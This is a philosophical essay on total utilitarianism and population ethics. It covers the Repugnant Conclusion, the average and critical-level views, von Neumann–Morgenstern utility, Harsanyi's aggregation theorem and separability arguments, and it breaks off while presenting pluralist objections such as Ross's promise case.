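# Total utilitarianism and whether a formal theory of ethics leaves out what people value

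## What total utilitarianism says and what a utility function is

Total utilitarianism is the view in moral philosophy that one outcome is better than another exactly when its sum of welfare is greater, and that we ought to bring about the best outcome. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, expressed as a number, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for that being. The view descends from Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, and part of its appeal is that we can compare any two outcomes by their totals alone.

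Total utilitarianism runs into trouble because a large enough population can make up for low welfare. If ten billion people, somewhat more than now live on Earth, each have an excellent life at welfare 100, their total welfare is one trillion. A trillion people at welfare 1, whose lives are only just better than nothing, have the same total, so the two worlds are equally good under the theory. Adding one more person at welfare 1 makes the crowded world better. More generally, for n people at level h and any positive level e, however small, a population larger than n × h / e living at level e has a greater total.

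Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, named this the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people who all live very well, some far larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit illustrated the arithmetic with bottles of milk. Two bottles that are each more than half full hold more than one full bottle, and the most milk might be in a heap of bottles that hold only a drop each. He had in mind drab lives with little happiness, not lives in which great joys narrowly outweigh great agonies. The claim is about which world would be better, whether or not anyone could create it. Parfit granted that, with finite resources, the greatest sum of happiness would not in fact come from an enormous population of barely happy people.

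The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had come close to the same thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) includes a passage in which he observed that utilitarians should want population to grow past the point where average happiness peaks, until total happiness peaks. Sidgwick was writing about happiness, but adopting a different account of the good life does not remove the problem. Parfit stated the total principle once for happiness and once for "whatever makes life worth living", and the conclusion follows from both versions.

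### The parts of the view

Total utilitarianism combines several claims, and most critics object to only one or two of them. It helps to distinguish these claims before taking up the long, separate debate over whether the Repugnant Conclusion refutes the view.

Total utilitarianism combines four claims. The first, consequentialism, is that only outcomes matter. How a result came about (by a killing, say, or a broken promise) counts only through its further effects. The second, welfarism, is that nothing in an outcome counts except welfare. A dead language or a wilderness that nobody visits matters only to the extent that it makes some being's life go better or worse. The third is that welfare is summed, so many small gains can outweigh one large loss, and the distribution is irrelevant. One person at 95 and another at 6 total 101, which is better than two people at 50, who total 100. The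 fourth is that a bigger sum is always better, without a ceiling and whatever its source. The survey article *Population Ethics* explains that the total view makes no distinction between extra welfare for people who already exist and extra welfare in the lives of new people.

These claims really do come apart. Sen (1979), in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, set out to criticise utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism at all. And the familiar objections hit different places:

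- The complaint that a simple theory leaves out what people care about is mainly an attack on welfarism. How much damage it does depends on what goes into welfare. If welfare is only pleasure, a great deal is missing. If it also covers friendship, understanding and achievement, much of that comes back in, and the theory is no longer so simple.
- The Repugnant Conclusion needs summation together with the claim that a bigger sum is always better. Someone who thinks that pleasure is the only good can reject it, and someone who thinks that art and knowledge are part of a good life can be stuck with it.
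- Replaceability, the claim that killing one being is made good by creating another whose life is equally good, can fail in two places. A critic who thinks killing is wrong whatever follows denies consequentialism. A critic who thinks a new life cannot make up for a lost one denies that the source of the welfare is irrelevant.
- The worries about animals begin with welfarism, because any creature whose life can go well or badly has a number, and they get their size from summation, because there are so many animals.

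### Three formulas

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of beings, or different beings, exist. Two rivals of the total view come up throughout it. The average view ranks outcomes by welfare per person. On the critical-level view, adding a life improves an outcome only if its welfare exceeds a fixed positive level. With N for the number of people, Q for their average welfare and α for the critical level, *Population Ethics* gives the three as:

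- total view: N × Q
- average view: Q
- critical-level view: N × (Q − α)

Three small populations are enough to distinguish them. In Few, ten people live at welfare 10; in Middling, thirty live at 5; and in Many, two hundred live at 1. The critical level is 2.

| Population | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (10 people at 10) | 100, third | 10, first | 80, second |
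| Middling (30 people at 5) | 150, second | 5, second | 90, first |
| Many (200 people at 1) | 200, first | 1, third | −200, third |

A different outcome is best on each view, but only because the populations differ in size. If N is fixed, the total is the average times a constant and the critical-level value is the total minus a constant, so all three rank the outcomes in the same order. Two people can therefore agree on every question about how to treat the people who exist and still disagree about how many people there should be.

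The total view is the critical-level view with α set to zero, and the ranking depends on α. In this example, Many ranks first when α is below about 0.3, and Few ranks above Middling when α is above 2.5.

The average view and the critical-level view both avoid the original conclusion about the crowded world, but each has other implications that are hard to accept. On the average view, adding a million people at −99 to a world with one person at −100 makes it better, because the average rises. On the critical-level view, the two hundred people in Many count for −200, even though all of them have lives worth living. Twenty people at −8, whose lives are worse than nothing, also count for −200, so a world of nineteen such people would be better than Many. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, also points out that on a critical-level view a large enough population living just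 above the critical level is still better than any population of excellent lives, though this is easier to accept if lives at that level are reasonably good.

On the average view, the average has to include every life that is ever lived. If it included only the people alive after we act, then, as Parfit notes, killing everyone except the most ecstatic would count as an improvement.

### Two meanings of "utility"

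So far the numbers have measured welfare. Many writers would have called them "utilities", a word that has caused a good deal of confusion. Broome (1991) recounts in *Utility* that Bentham used the word for a kind of usefulness, the tendency of an act to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. Economists later gave it two other meanings. They sometimes use a person's "utility" to mean her good, or how well her life is going for her, and sometimes to mean the value of a function that represents her preferences, so that one thing has more utility than another if and only if she prefers it.

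A person's preference utility and welfare can differ. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger, and would do it again, prefers the outcome in which she gives it, so that outcome has the higher preference utility for her by definition. Her welfare may well be lower, because she has a scar, misses some weeks of work and is left with one kidney. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome advises philosophers to stop using "utility" for a person's good, since "good" and "wellbeing" already have that meaning. On that advice, "welfare" is the word for how well a life goes, and a utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number so that better or preferred outcomes get higher numbers, whatever makes them so.

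### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Utility functions owe much of their standing to a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between gambles, where a gamble gives each possible outcome a probability, and a certain outcome counts as a gamble with probability 1. The theorem rests on four axioms, which the researcher Abram Demski lists in roughly this form, for any gambles L, M and N:

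1. Completeness: the person prefers L to M, or prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then she likes L at least as much as N.
3. Continuity: if M lies between L and N in her ranking, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between M and a gamble with chance p of L and chance 1 − p of N.
4. Independence: if she likes L at least as much as M, she also likes a gamble with some chance of L, and N otherwise, at least as much as the same gamble with M in place of L. The reverse holds too.

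Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy these four axioms, there is a function u on outcomes such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u, the average of u weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Conversely, if she ranks gambles by the expected value of some function on outcomes, her preferences satisfy the axioms. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) gives a formal proof of both results.

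Peterson's textbook proof, *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, constructs a utility function for a finite set of prizes. It assigns 1 to the best prize and 0 to the worst. By continuity, a person is indifferent between each prize in between and some gamble on the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that gamble can serve as the prize's utility. Independence then lets us replace each prize in a more complicated gamble with its matching gamble, until only chances of the best and the worst remain.

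The axioms constrain how a person's preferences fit together but leave open what the person values. Suppose Ana likes Few best and Many least, and is indifferent between Middling for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of Few and a 30 per cent chance of Many. Her utilities are then 1 for Few, 0.7 for Middling and 0 for Many. Ben is a total utilitarian who ranks gambles by their expected total welfare. His utilities are 1 for Many, 0.5 for Middling and 0 for Few, because Middling's total welfare of 150 is halfway between Few's 100 and Many's 200. Ana and Ben rank the three in opposite orders, yet both satisfy every axiom, as would someone who cared only about the number of surviving languages.

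The function is also unique only up to scale and zero point. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves them representing the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. These changes preserve the ratios between differences in utility, so Ana's step from Many up to Middling is 7/3 the size of her step from Middling up to Few on every such scale.

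Total utilitarianism needs more than that, because adding welfare across people requires a common unit. Suppose one person's utilities are 1 for a concert and 0 for a walk, and another's are 0 and 3. The walk has the higher total, 3 to 1. Multiplying the first person's utilities by ten doesn't change her preferences, but it gives the concert the higher total, 10 to 3. Comparing populations of different sizes also requires a fixed zero. Subtracting 2 from everybody's welfare turns the total formula into the critical-level formula above, which ranked Middling first instead of Many. If we can choose the zero freely, we can't distinguish the two views.

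The economist Kenneth Arrow thought the theorem gave no reason to believe that preference utility measures the size of even one person's gains in welfare. In a passage that Broome quotes, Arrow remarked that one could square every utility and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. Broome's own example is a person choosing between one unit of benefit for sure and an even chance of two units or none. If her utility were her welfare, she would have to be indifferent, but the sure unit is quite plausibly better for her. If her utility is instead the square root of her welfare, the sure unit has utility 1 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.71, so she takes the sure unit without breaking any of the axioms. John Harsanyi held that such utilities do measure welfare. His own theorem, which is part of the case for adding up welfare, supports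 that position better than the word "utility" does.

Writers still slide from one meaning of "utility" to the other. In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) argues that a program trained by reinforcement learning, which learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can, is in effect a hedonistic act utilitarian. The program and the utilitarian are alike in that both choose by results and both maximise. But a chess program rewarded for winning is not adding up anyone's welfare, let alone everyone's. Total utilitarianism shares maximising with every theory that has a utility function, and the dispute is over what to put in the function.

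### Three questions to keep apart

"A formal theory leaves out what people value" can therefore mean at least three things. One is that the sum of welfare leaves something out. A single convincing case would establish this, such as two outcomes with equal sums where one is plainly better. The same case would count against any other function that ranks the two outcomes as equal or in the wrong order. If both outcomes contain the same number of people, that includes the average and critical-level views. The case would not count against functions that rank the pair correctly, which might include one that gives extra weight to the worst off if the outcomes differ in how equally welfare is distributed.

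The claim that a formal theory of ethics leaves out what people value can mean that any simple utility function leaves something out. A list of counterexamples to the total view isn't enough to show this, because a different short formula might handle each one. A critic has to argue that what people care about is too varied for any short rule to capture, and could still accept a utility function with many terms.

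The complaint that a formal theory leaves out what people value can also be an objection to using numbers at all, which adding terms to the function would not answer. If neither of two outcomes is better and they are not equally good, the ranking is incomplete and single numbers cannot represent it. Some complete rankings also have no function that represents them. Broome gives the example of leximin, which compares the worst-off people in two outcomes first and looks at the second worst-off only to break a tie, and so on upwards. The rule is easy to follow, but no real-valued function represents it across all possible distributions of welfare. A violation of independence is less drastic, because the outcomes may still have numbers even though the person does not rank gambles by their expected value.

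## The case for adding up welfare

Most people who accept total utilitarianism begin with impartiality. Henry Sidgwick held that anyone who thinks clearly can see that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. Peter Singer starts from the principle that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. A toothache in Lagos is as bad as an equally painful one in Leeds. If we can stop either one toothache or two others like it, and all else is equal, we should stop the two.

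J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarianism in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), but he doubted that anyone could prove ultimate ethical principles or simply see that they are true. He appealed instead to generalized benevolence, the wish that all humanity, or perhaps all sentient beings, should be happy, and he expected to find it in anyone worth discussing ethics with. A person who has this feeling but keeps a rule when breaking it would prevent misery can be accused of heartlessness. Smart thought promise-keeping depended too much on social convention to be an ultimate principle. He admitted that it is harder to argue against a view that adds principles of fair distribution to utilitarianism.

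People who value impartiality usually also think that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. If a change leaves every life exactly as good as it was, it is hard to say for whose sake we should welcome or regret it. The economist John Harsanyi wanted moral judgement to exclude "impersonal cultural values" and any interests of a state beyond those of its citizens. Utilitarianism is also attractively simple, since a utilitarian needs no list of duties and no rule for what to do when duties clash. Whether simplicity is also evidence of truth is a separate dispute.

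None of this implies that we should add up welfare. Someone could care about everybody impartially, care only about how well their lives go, and still give most weight to the worst off. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham told his readers to sum up the good and bad tendencies of an act for each person without explaining why, and that Mill hardly stated the claim. Harsanyi later gave an argument for summing.

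### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived addition from assumptions about gambles. He wrote about what individuals and society prefer. Broome later restated the theorem in terms of what is good for people and good overall, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, follow him. In that form there are three assumptions:

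1. For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Economists call the last assumption the ex ante Pareto principle, "ex ante" because it concerns people's prospects before anyone knows how the gamble turns out. From these assumptions it follows that overall goodness has a utility function of the form

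U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utilities and the weights w₁ to wₙ are all positive.

Two people can both prefer a bet because each wrongly expects to win it, and Greaves reports the objection that people's factual beliefs don't deserve the deference we owe to their tastes. Broome's restatement avoids this difficulty, because agreement of that kind never arises when we assess everyone's prospects with the same probabilities.

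Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem for two people, Ann and Bob, who each get a piece of fruit. For both, a banana is best (utility 1) and a coconut is worst (utility 0). Suppose that an apple has utility 0.6 for Ann, meaning it is exactly as good for her as a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut. A strawberry has utility 0.8 for Bob. U measures overall goodness, and we can set it at 0 if both get coconuts and 1 if both get bananas. We want to find U when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

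Consider two ways of using a fair coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann apple, Bob strawberry | Ann coconut, Bob coconut |
| Apart | Ann apple, Bob coconut | Ann coconut, Bob strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both gambles, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both. Each gamble is therefore as good as the other for Ann and for Bob, and by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, so, writing Ann's fruit before Bob's,

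½U(apple, strawberry) + ½U(coconut, coconut) = ½U(apple, coconut) + ½U(coconut, strawberry).

Since two coconuts count for 0, this reduces to

U(apple, strawberry) = U(apple, coconut) + U(coconut, strawberry).

We have already split overall value into a part for Ann and a part for Bob. To find Ann's part, we compare outcomes in which Bob always gets a coconut. An apple is as good for Ann as a 60 per cent chance of a banana, and swapping one for the other makes no difference to Bob, so U(apple, coconut) is 0.6 times U(banana, coconut), which we call Ann's weight. By the same reasoning, U(coconut, strawberry) is 0.8 times U(coconut, banana), which is Bob's weight. U(apple, strawberry) is therefore 0.6 × Ann's weight + 0.8 × Bob's weight. Different fruits would change only the utilities, here 0.6 and 0.8, and each additional person would add a term to the sum.

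The proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can be combined with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi relied on this assumption from the start but didn't state it until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it is harmless, because ethics can consider cases that are merely possible. There are also proofs without this assumption, but they don't determine a unique set of weights.

The comparison between Together and Apart is the step people resist. In Apart, one person always gets something good while the other gets a coconut. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer Together, and so has to reject the Pareto principle for gambles. A defender can reply that the welfare numbers already include envy and resentment, since these make lives go worse. Any remaining inequality harms nobody, so it is hard to say for whose sake Together is better. I see no neutral way to settle this, and neither side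 has offered one.

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond challenged a different assumption, that the independence axiom applies to overall goodness. Suppose there is only one dose of a drug, and giving it to Ann would be as good as giving it to Bob. Independence implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann. Many people think the toss is better because it is fairer.

*Harsanyi's trick* objects to the theorem as a whole by applying the same mathematics to holidays, each described by its distance and its length on scales from 0 to 1. A far trip with no stay and a full stay at home each have value 1, and no holiday has value 0. The paper then adds lotteries between holidays, values them by their expected value, and defines the "distance" and "length" of a lottery as averages. If value still depends only on distance and length, it must equal distance plus length. This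 makes diminishing returns to travel impossible, although no step seemed to rule them out.

The holiday argument wrongly assumes that an even chance of staying at home or crossing the world must be worth the same as a certain trip halfway. The matching assumption about people is that the overall value of a gamble depends only on how good a prospect it gives each of them. If the numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, a person's average utility does measure how good her prospect is. So the holiday example shows which assumption the argument mostly depends on, but it gives us little reason to reject the version about people.

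Later theorists have reached similar results from weaker assumptions. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) drops the continuity and completeness axioms and allows infinite populations. Overall value is still a linear function of individuals' values, and for finite populations it is still a sum, although the "values" may no longer be single numbers. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) considers people who are unsure of their own tastes, so each has a set of utility functions. It adds a principle for cases where some people reserve judgement: if nobody thinks A at least as good as B, society shouldn't either. Given one pair of outcomes that everybody ranks the same way, society's own set then contains a weighted sum of the functions we get by picking any one from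 each person. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) relaxes the Pareto principle, so that society need only avoid options significantly worse than one that everyone prefers. Small departures from the principle then lead to small departures from a weighted sum. These results help against critics who doubt that we can compare everything, but do little against Diamond, who objects to independence, or the egalitarian, who objects to Pareto.

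### What makes the weights equal

The theorem allows Ann's weight to be 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. To make the weights equal, we need a principle of impartiality, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Suppose a banana would make Ann as well off as it would make Bob, and the same is true of a coconut. Then giving Ann the banana and Bob the coconut is as good as doing the reverse, so the two weights are equal. They add up to 1 because two bananas count for 1, so each weight is 0.5. The apple and strawberry together therefore have a value of 0.7.

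Harsanyi also had a more direct argument for equal weights. He imagined an observer choosing between societies, with an equal chance of becoming anyone in the society he chose and taking on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If the observer is rational in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense, he will choose the society with the highest mean utility. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's claim that this follows "without any additional ethical postulates". That seems too generous, since the equal chance of being anyone is itself an ethical postulate. John Rawls later used a similar device, but had his choosers consider only the worst position they might end up in.

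The observer argument is also an awkward fit for total utilitarianism, because an observer who is certain to be somebody, when choosing between populations of different sizes, will pick the one with the higher average welfare, even if its total is lower.

### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Amartya Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it had anything to do with utilitarianism. Harsanyi adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which might be the square roots of people's welfare, as in Broome's example. If Ann and Bob both have welfare 5, or one has 10 and the other has 0, the sum of welfare is 10 either way. The sum of square roots is about 4.5 for the equal outcome and 3.2 for the unequal one. Someone who ranks outcomes by the sum of square roots satisfies every assumption of the theorem, along with impartiality, and is a prioritarian,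 someone who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

Even so, anyone who accepts the theorem's assumptions and is cautious about risks within a life must also care how welfare is spread between lives. If a certain welfare of 5 is better for a person than a coin toss between 10 and 0, then it is better for two people to have 5 each than for one to have 10 and the other 0. If the certain 5 and the toss are equally good for her, the two distributions are equally good.

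To get from there to utilitarianism, Harsanyi needs what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. Broome's example of a choice between a sure unit of benefit and an even chance of two units or none already makes this look implausible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Given impartiality, they argue, the right attitude to risk in welfare must be the same for everyone, and risk neutrality stands out because it treats gains and losses symmetrically. This is suggestive at best, because a moderate degree of caution could also be the same for everyone.

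Greaves gives a more ambitious reply, arguing that before decision theory "well-being" had no definite quantitative meaning for Harsanyi to get wrong. Someone moving cubic packages through doorways can tell which of two is bigger by seeing which doorways they fit through. But "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and our ordinary use of "big" doesn't settle which. Similarly, relativity separated two quantities that Newton's followers had both called "mass". Just as physicists were free to choose which one to call "mass", Harsanyi was free to choose a scale on which steps in welfare are equal when they trade off equally in gambles.

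Sen granted that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are useful for predicting choices under uncertainty, but saw no obligation to use them whenever one talks about welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to act like a utilitarian while refusing the name, and called this a "camouflage operation".

Whether Greaves is right depends on whether we have another way to measure gaps in welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider several methods. Health economists ask how many people in one condition would balance one person in another, but this assumes that benefits to different people add up. Asking how many years in a poor state are worth one year in a good state assumes that a life is the sum of its years. The method that assumes least is to ask directly whether going from a neutral life to a middling one is as big an improvement as going from the middling life to a good one. If people can answer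 that with any confidence, and their answers don't match their attitude to gambles, then Sen's objection stands. If they are only guessing, Greaves has the stronger case.

On Harsanyi's scale, though, saying that a life at 100 is a hundred times as good as a life at 1 means that a life at 1 for sure is exactly as good for someone as a 1 per cent chance of a life at 100 and a 99 per cent chance of a neutral life. So if someone thought two lives at 5 were better than one at 10 and one at 0, Greaves's reply shows that she should relabel the levels, but it doesn't refute her judgement.

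### Whether there is a common scale

Another objection is that even if each person's numbers measure something, we can't add them across people. Rescaling one person's utilities can reverse the totals, as with the concert and the walk. Suppose policy X gives Ann 10 and Bob 0, and policy Y gives Ann 0 and Bob 6. X has the higher total, but if we double Bob's utilities, Y leads by 12 to 10.

| Policy | Ann | Bob | Sum | Sum with Bob's scale doubled |
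|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If the choice of scale is arbitrary, so is the choice between X and Y.

Harsanyi's theorem still holds, because his sum is weighted. If we double Bob's utilities, we halve his weight, which brings Y back to 6. But the same question then arises about the weights. Harsanyi answered that anyone whose moral choices satisfy the assumptions acts as if she had compared Ann's gains with Bob's, much as a rational gambler acts as if she had assigned probabilities, whether or not any facts support the numbers. This is true, but it is also true of someone who gives Ann nine times Bob's weight out of snobbery. To criticise the snob, we have to be able to say that Bob's gain is really as large as Ann's.

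Broome thinks that ethical judgements help determine how large one person's benefit is compared with another's. If we judge that a benefit to Bob counts for more than a benefit to Ann, that judgement is part of what fixes the sizes of the two benefits, and the quantities are defined so that their total equals the general good. The philosopher Nebel disagrees and prefers to think that there is some way of comparing people that doesn't depend on such judgements. Broome's proposal would justify adding benefits, but we couldn't find out which policy is better by adding, because we would need to know which is better before we had numbers to add.

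The more direct reply is that we compare people's welfare all the time. A nurse with one dose of morphine gives it to the patient with burns rather than the one with a mild headache, and her decision doesn't rest on an arbitrary choice of units. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends such comparisons and proposes as a unit the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, which the Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth had also used. The unit is a real one, but it only suits people who think welfare is happiness. It also has the odd effect that someone who notices finer differences gets more units from the same improvement, and so has a stronger claim to it.

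I think the objection shows that we can't derive a sum of welfare from preferences alone. It rules out adding welfare only if we also accept that the nurse has no grounds for her choice. The average view, the critical-level view and prioritarianism also need comparisons between people. But Harsanyi's framework requires precise comparisons rather than rough ones, as well as exact probabilities. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* acknowledges that this may be more information than anyone can have in most situations that call for ethics, and offers a version of the theorem designed to need less.

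### When the number of people changes

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population. The Pareto principle compares gambles by how good they are for each member of a given group, so it does not apply to choices about whether somebody will exist. The best-known way to extend the case for adding up welfare to such choices is through separability, the principle that the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on people the choice does not affect.

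Separability supports addition even without gambles or new people. The economist Marcus Fleming proved a theorem to this effect in 1952, and Harsanyi adopted it. Suppose there are three people, Ann, Bob and Cat. We choose a small gain to Ann as a unit, and divide Bob's and Cat's possible gains into steps that are each exactly as valuable overall as that unit. We then use Bob's first step to divide the rest of Ann's gains in the same way. By separability, a step for Bob is worth a step for Cat however much Ann has, so we can move steps from one person to another without changing the overall value. We can therefore convert any outcome into one where Ann has all the steps, and compare outcomes by counting her steps. Sen's objection applies here too, because the steps are equal in moral value but needn't be equal in welfare.

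The standard example for changing populations involves ancient Egypt, and Jeff McMahan was discussing it by 1981. Suppose that a hundred people alive now have welfare 40, that a hundred ancient Egyptians are the only other people who ever live, and that a couple could have a child whose welfare would be 50, with no effect on anyone else. If the Egyptians had welfare 30, the average over all lives is 35 and the child would raise it, but if they had welfare 80, the average is 60 and the child would lower it. On the average view, whether the couple should have the child therefore depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. On the total view, the child adds 50 in either case, or 48 if a critical level of 2 is subtracted from each person's welfare.

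One could try to keep averages but make the Egyptians' welfare irrelevant to the couple's choice by averaging within each generation and adding up the results. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* argues that this answers only a narrow version of the objection. The welfare of strangers born this year on the far side of the galaxy would still affect whether the couple should have their child.

It is less clear how much the example proves. Almost nobody thinks that the dead or the unreachable should make a difference here. Full separability is a stronger principle because it also covers the people next door, and someone who cares about inequality between neighbours can reject it there while agreeing about Egypt. Fleming defended separability on the grounds that it lets us set aside what we don't know about parts of the world we cannot affect, and gave Martians and people in the far future as examples.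 Like the Egypt example, this defence is strongest for people who are far away.

Suppose we accept full separability. To compare populations of different sizes, we also need a critical level α, the level of welfare at which adding a person makes a population neither better nor worse. If such a level exists, separability implies that it can't depend on how anyone else is doing, so α is the same in every population. We can now add people at α to the smaller population, without changing its value, until both populations are the same size, and compare them by the fixed-population rule.

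In the earlier example, Few has ten people at 10, Middling has thirty at 5, and α is 2. Adding twenty people at 2 to Few raises its total to 140. Middling's total is 150, so Middling is better by 10, the same difference that the critical-level formula gave.

Separability therefore leads to the critical-level family, not specifically to total utilitarianism. The general formula, which allows for Sen's point about welfare, adds up g(welfare) − g(α) for everyone, where g is an increasing function and α is the critical level. If g rises more and more slowly, as the square root does, the view is prioritarian. If g is a straight line, it is the critical-level view, and if α is also zero, it is total utilitarianism. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, point out that all these additive views tend to make large changes in population size very important, and so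 to favour the long-term survival of humanity over the interests of people alive now.

Uncertainty about who will exist complicates the argument further. Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, note that a rule which multiplies people's transformed welfare and maximises the expected product also ignores unaffected people. Ranking certain outcomes by a product is the same as ranking them by a sum of logarithms, so the two kinds of rule can rank options differently only under risk. Spears and Zuber exclude the product by assuming neutrality about numbers, which means that ten billion equally good lives for certain are as good as an even chance of five or fifteen billion such lives. They also derive the additive family without assuming separability or the Pareto principle. For this they assume that if one possible person would have a better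 life than another, it is better for the one with the better life to have the higher chance of existing.

Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, get by with still weaker materials. They do not assume expected utility theory for society or for individuals. They assume that a gamble is better if it turns out better in every possible state of the world, and they add a principle about people who are certain to exist. Consider two equally likely states:

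| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann never exists, Bob 7 |
| G | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Ann never exists, Bob 1 |

The choice between F and G makes no difference to Ann. Bob is certain to exist, and he has an even chance of welfare 1 or 7 in F and of 1 or 9 in G. G is better for him, so according to their principle it is better overall. But expected average welfare is 4 in F and 3 in G, so the average view ranks F above G, even though F is worse for Bob and no better for Ann. Everyone in the example has a life worth living.

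Gustafsson and colleagues word their principle so that it doesn't apply to pairs like Together and Apart, which lets an egalitarian accept it. But she has to reject at least one of their other assumptions, because the full set implies the additive formula, which ranks such pairs as equal. She still disagrees with them about inequality, but now she has to object to axioms that seem less objectionable than Harsanyi's.

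### What puts the critical level at zero

None of these theorems fixes α. Spears and Zuber allow any critical level, and the principle about Bob doesn't compare a life with not existing. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't fix α either, because they leave the zero point of each person's scale free. Total utilitarians have to add the claim that adding a life that affects nobody else makes the outcome better if the life is good for the person who lives it, and worse if it is bad for that person.

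Only a level of zero satisfies both halves of this claim. If α is above zero, some lives worth living make the world worse, as those in Many did, and if it is below zero, some lives worse than nothing make the world better.

The claim goes further than the Pareto principle, which it resembles, because nobody is worse off if the couple have no child. Someone can accept that the child's life would be good for the child and still doubt that its absence is any kind of loss. The last step to total utilitarianism therefore requires a judgement about creating people that doesn't follow from impartiality between existing people.

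One can also deny that there is a single neutral level. Some philosophers propose a range, so that adding a life within it makes an outcome neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good. Some populations then can't be ranked against each other. Gustafsson and colleagues assume that all populations can be ranked when outcomes are certain, and they defend this partly by appeal to climate policy, which changes who will be born. If we could not compare populations with different members, we could not say that limiting global warming is better than letting temperatures rise steeply. That is a good reason to want some comparisons between different populations, but a weaker reason to think we can always make them, because an incomplete ranking could still put a cooler world above a much hotter one.

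## The case that a simple theory leaves values out

Harsanyi's theorem tells us how to combine people's welfare, on the assumption that an outcome can be better only by being better for someone. Many critics of utilitarianism reject that assumption, or think that something besides the outcome matters. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People value several things for their own sake, such as knowledge, friendship, fairness and keeping faith with others.
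2. A theory that counts only one of these things gives no weight to the loss of the rest, except where losing them also reduces the thing it counts.
3. So there are possible cases in which the theory favours giving up something precious for a slightly larger sum.
4. In at least some of these cases that would be a mistake, so the theory is false.

The argument works only if some things people value don't always increase total welfare. If fairness always raised the total, a utilitarian would never have to give any of it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* calls people who believe in a single ultimate value monists. A monist utilitarian holds that friendship and knowledge are valuable only because they contribute to happiness. But some views are monist in name only, because "welfare" may be a label for several things, including pleasure, health and a sense of achievement.

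Pluralists, who think there are several ultimate values, often appeal to regret. We can reasonably regret what we gave up even when we chose rightly, which would be odd if we had just taken more of the same thing instead of less. Monists, who think there is only one ultimate value, can explain some of this regret. If the only dose of a drug goes to Ann, we can regret that Bob went without, even though health is the only value involved. Monists have a harder time explaining regret when the same person gains and loses, as when someone gives up music for medicine and is glad she did.

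The thesis of the fragility of value holds that a future missing just one human value could be worth almost nothing. The omission argument is more modest, because the loss it describes need not be catastrophic.

### Ross's promise

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) imagined someone who has made a promise to A. Keeping it would produce 1,000 units of good for A, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, who was promised nothing. All the other consequences are equally good. A utilitarian has to break the promise for the sake of one unit, but Ross thought that only a much larger gain could justify this. He thought the same if both benefits would go to A, because the promise was to do A a particular service, not just to benefit A in some way.

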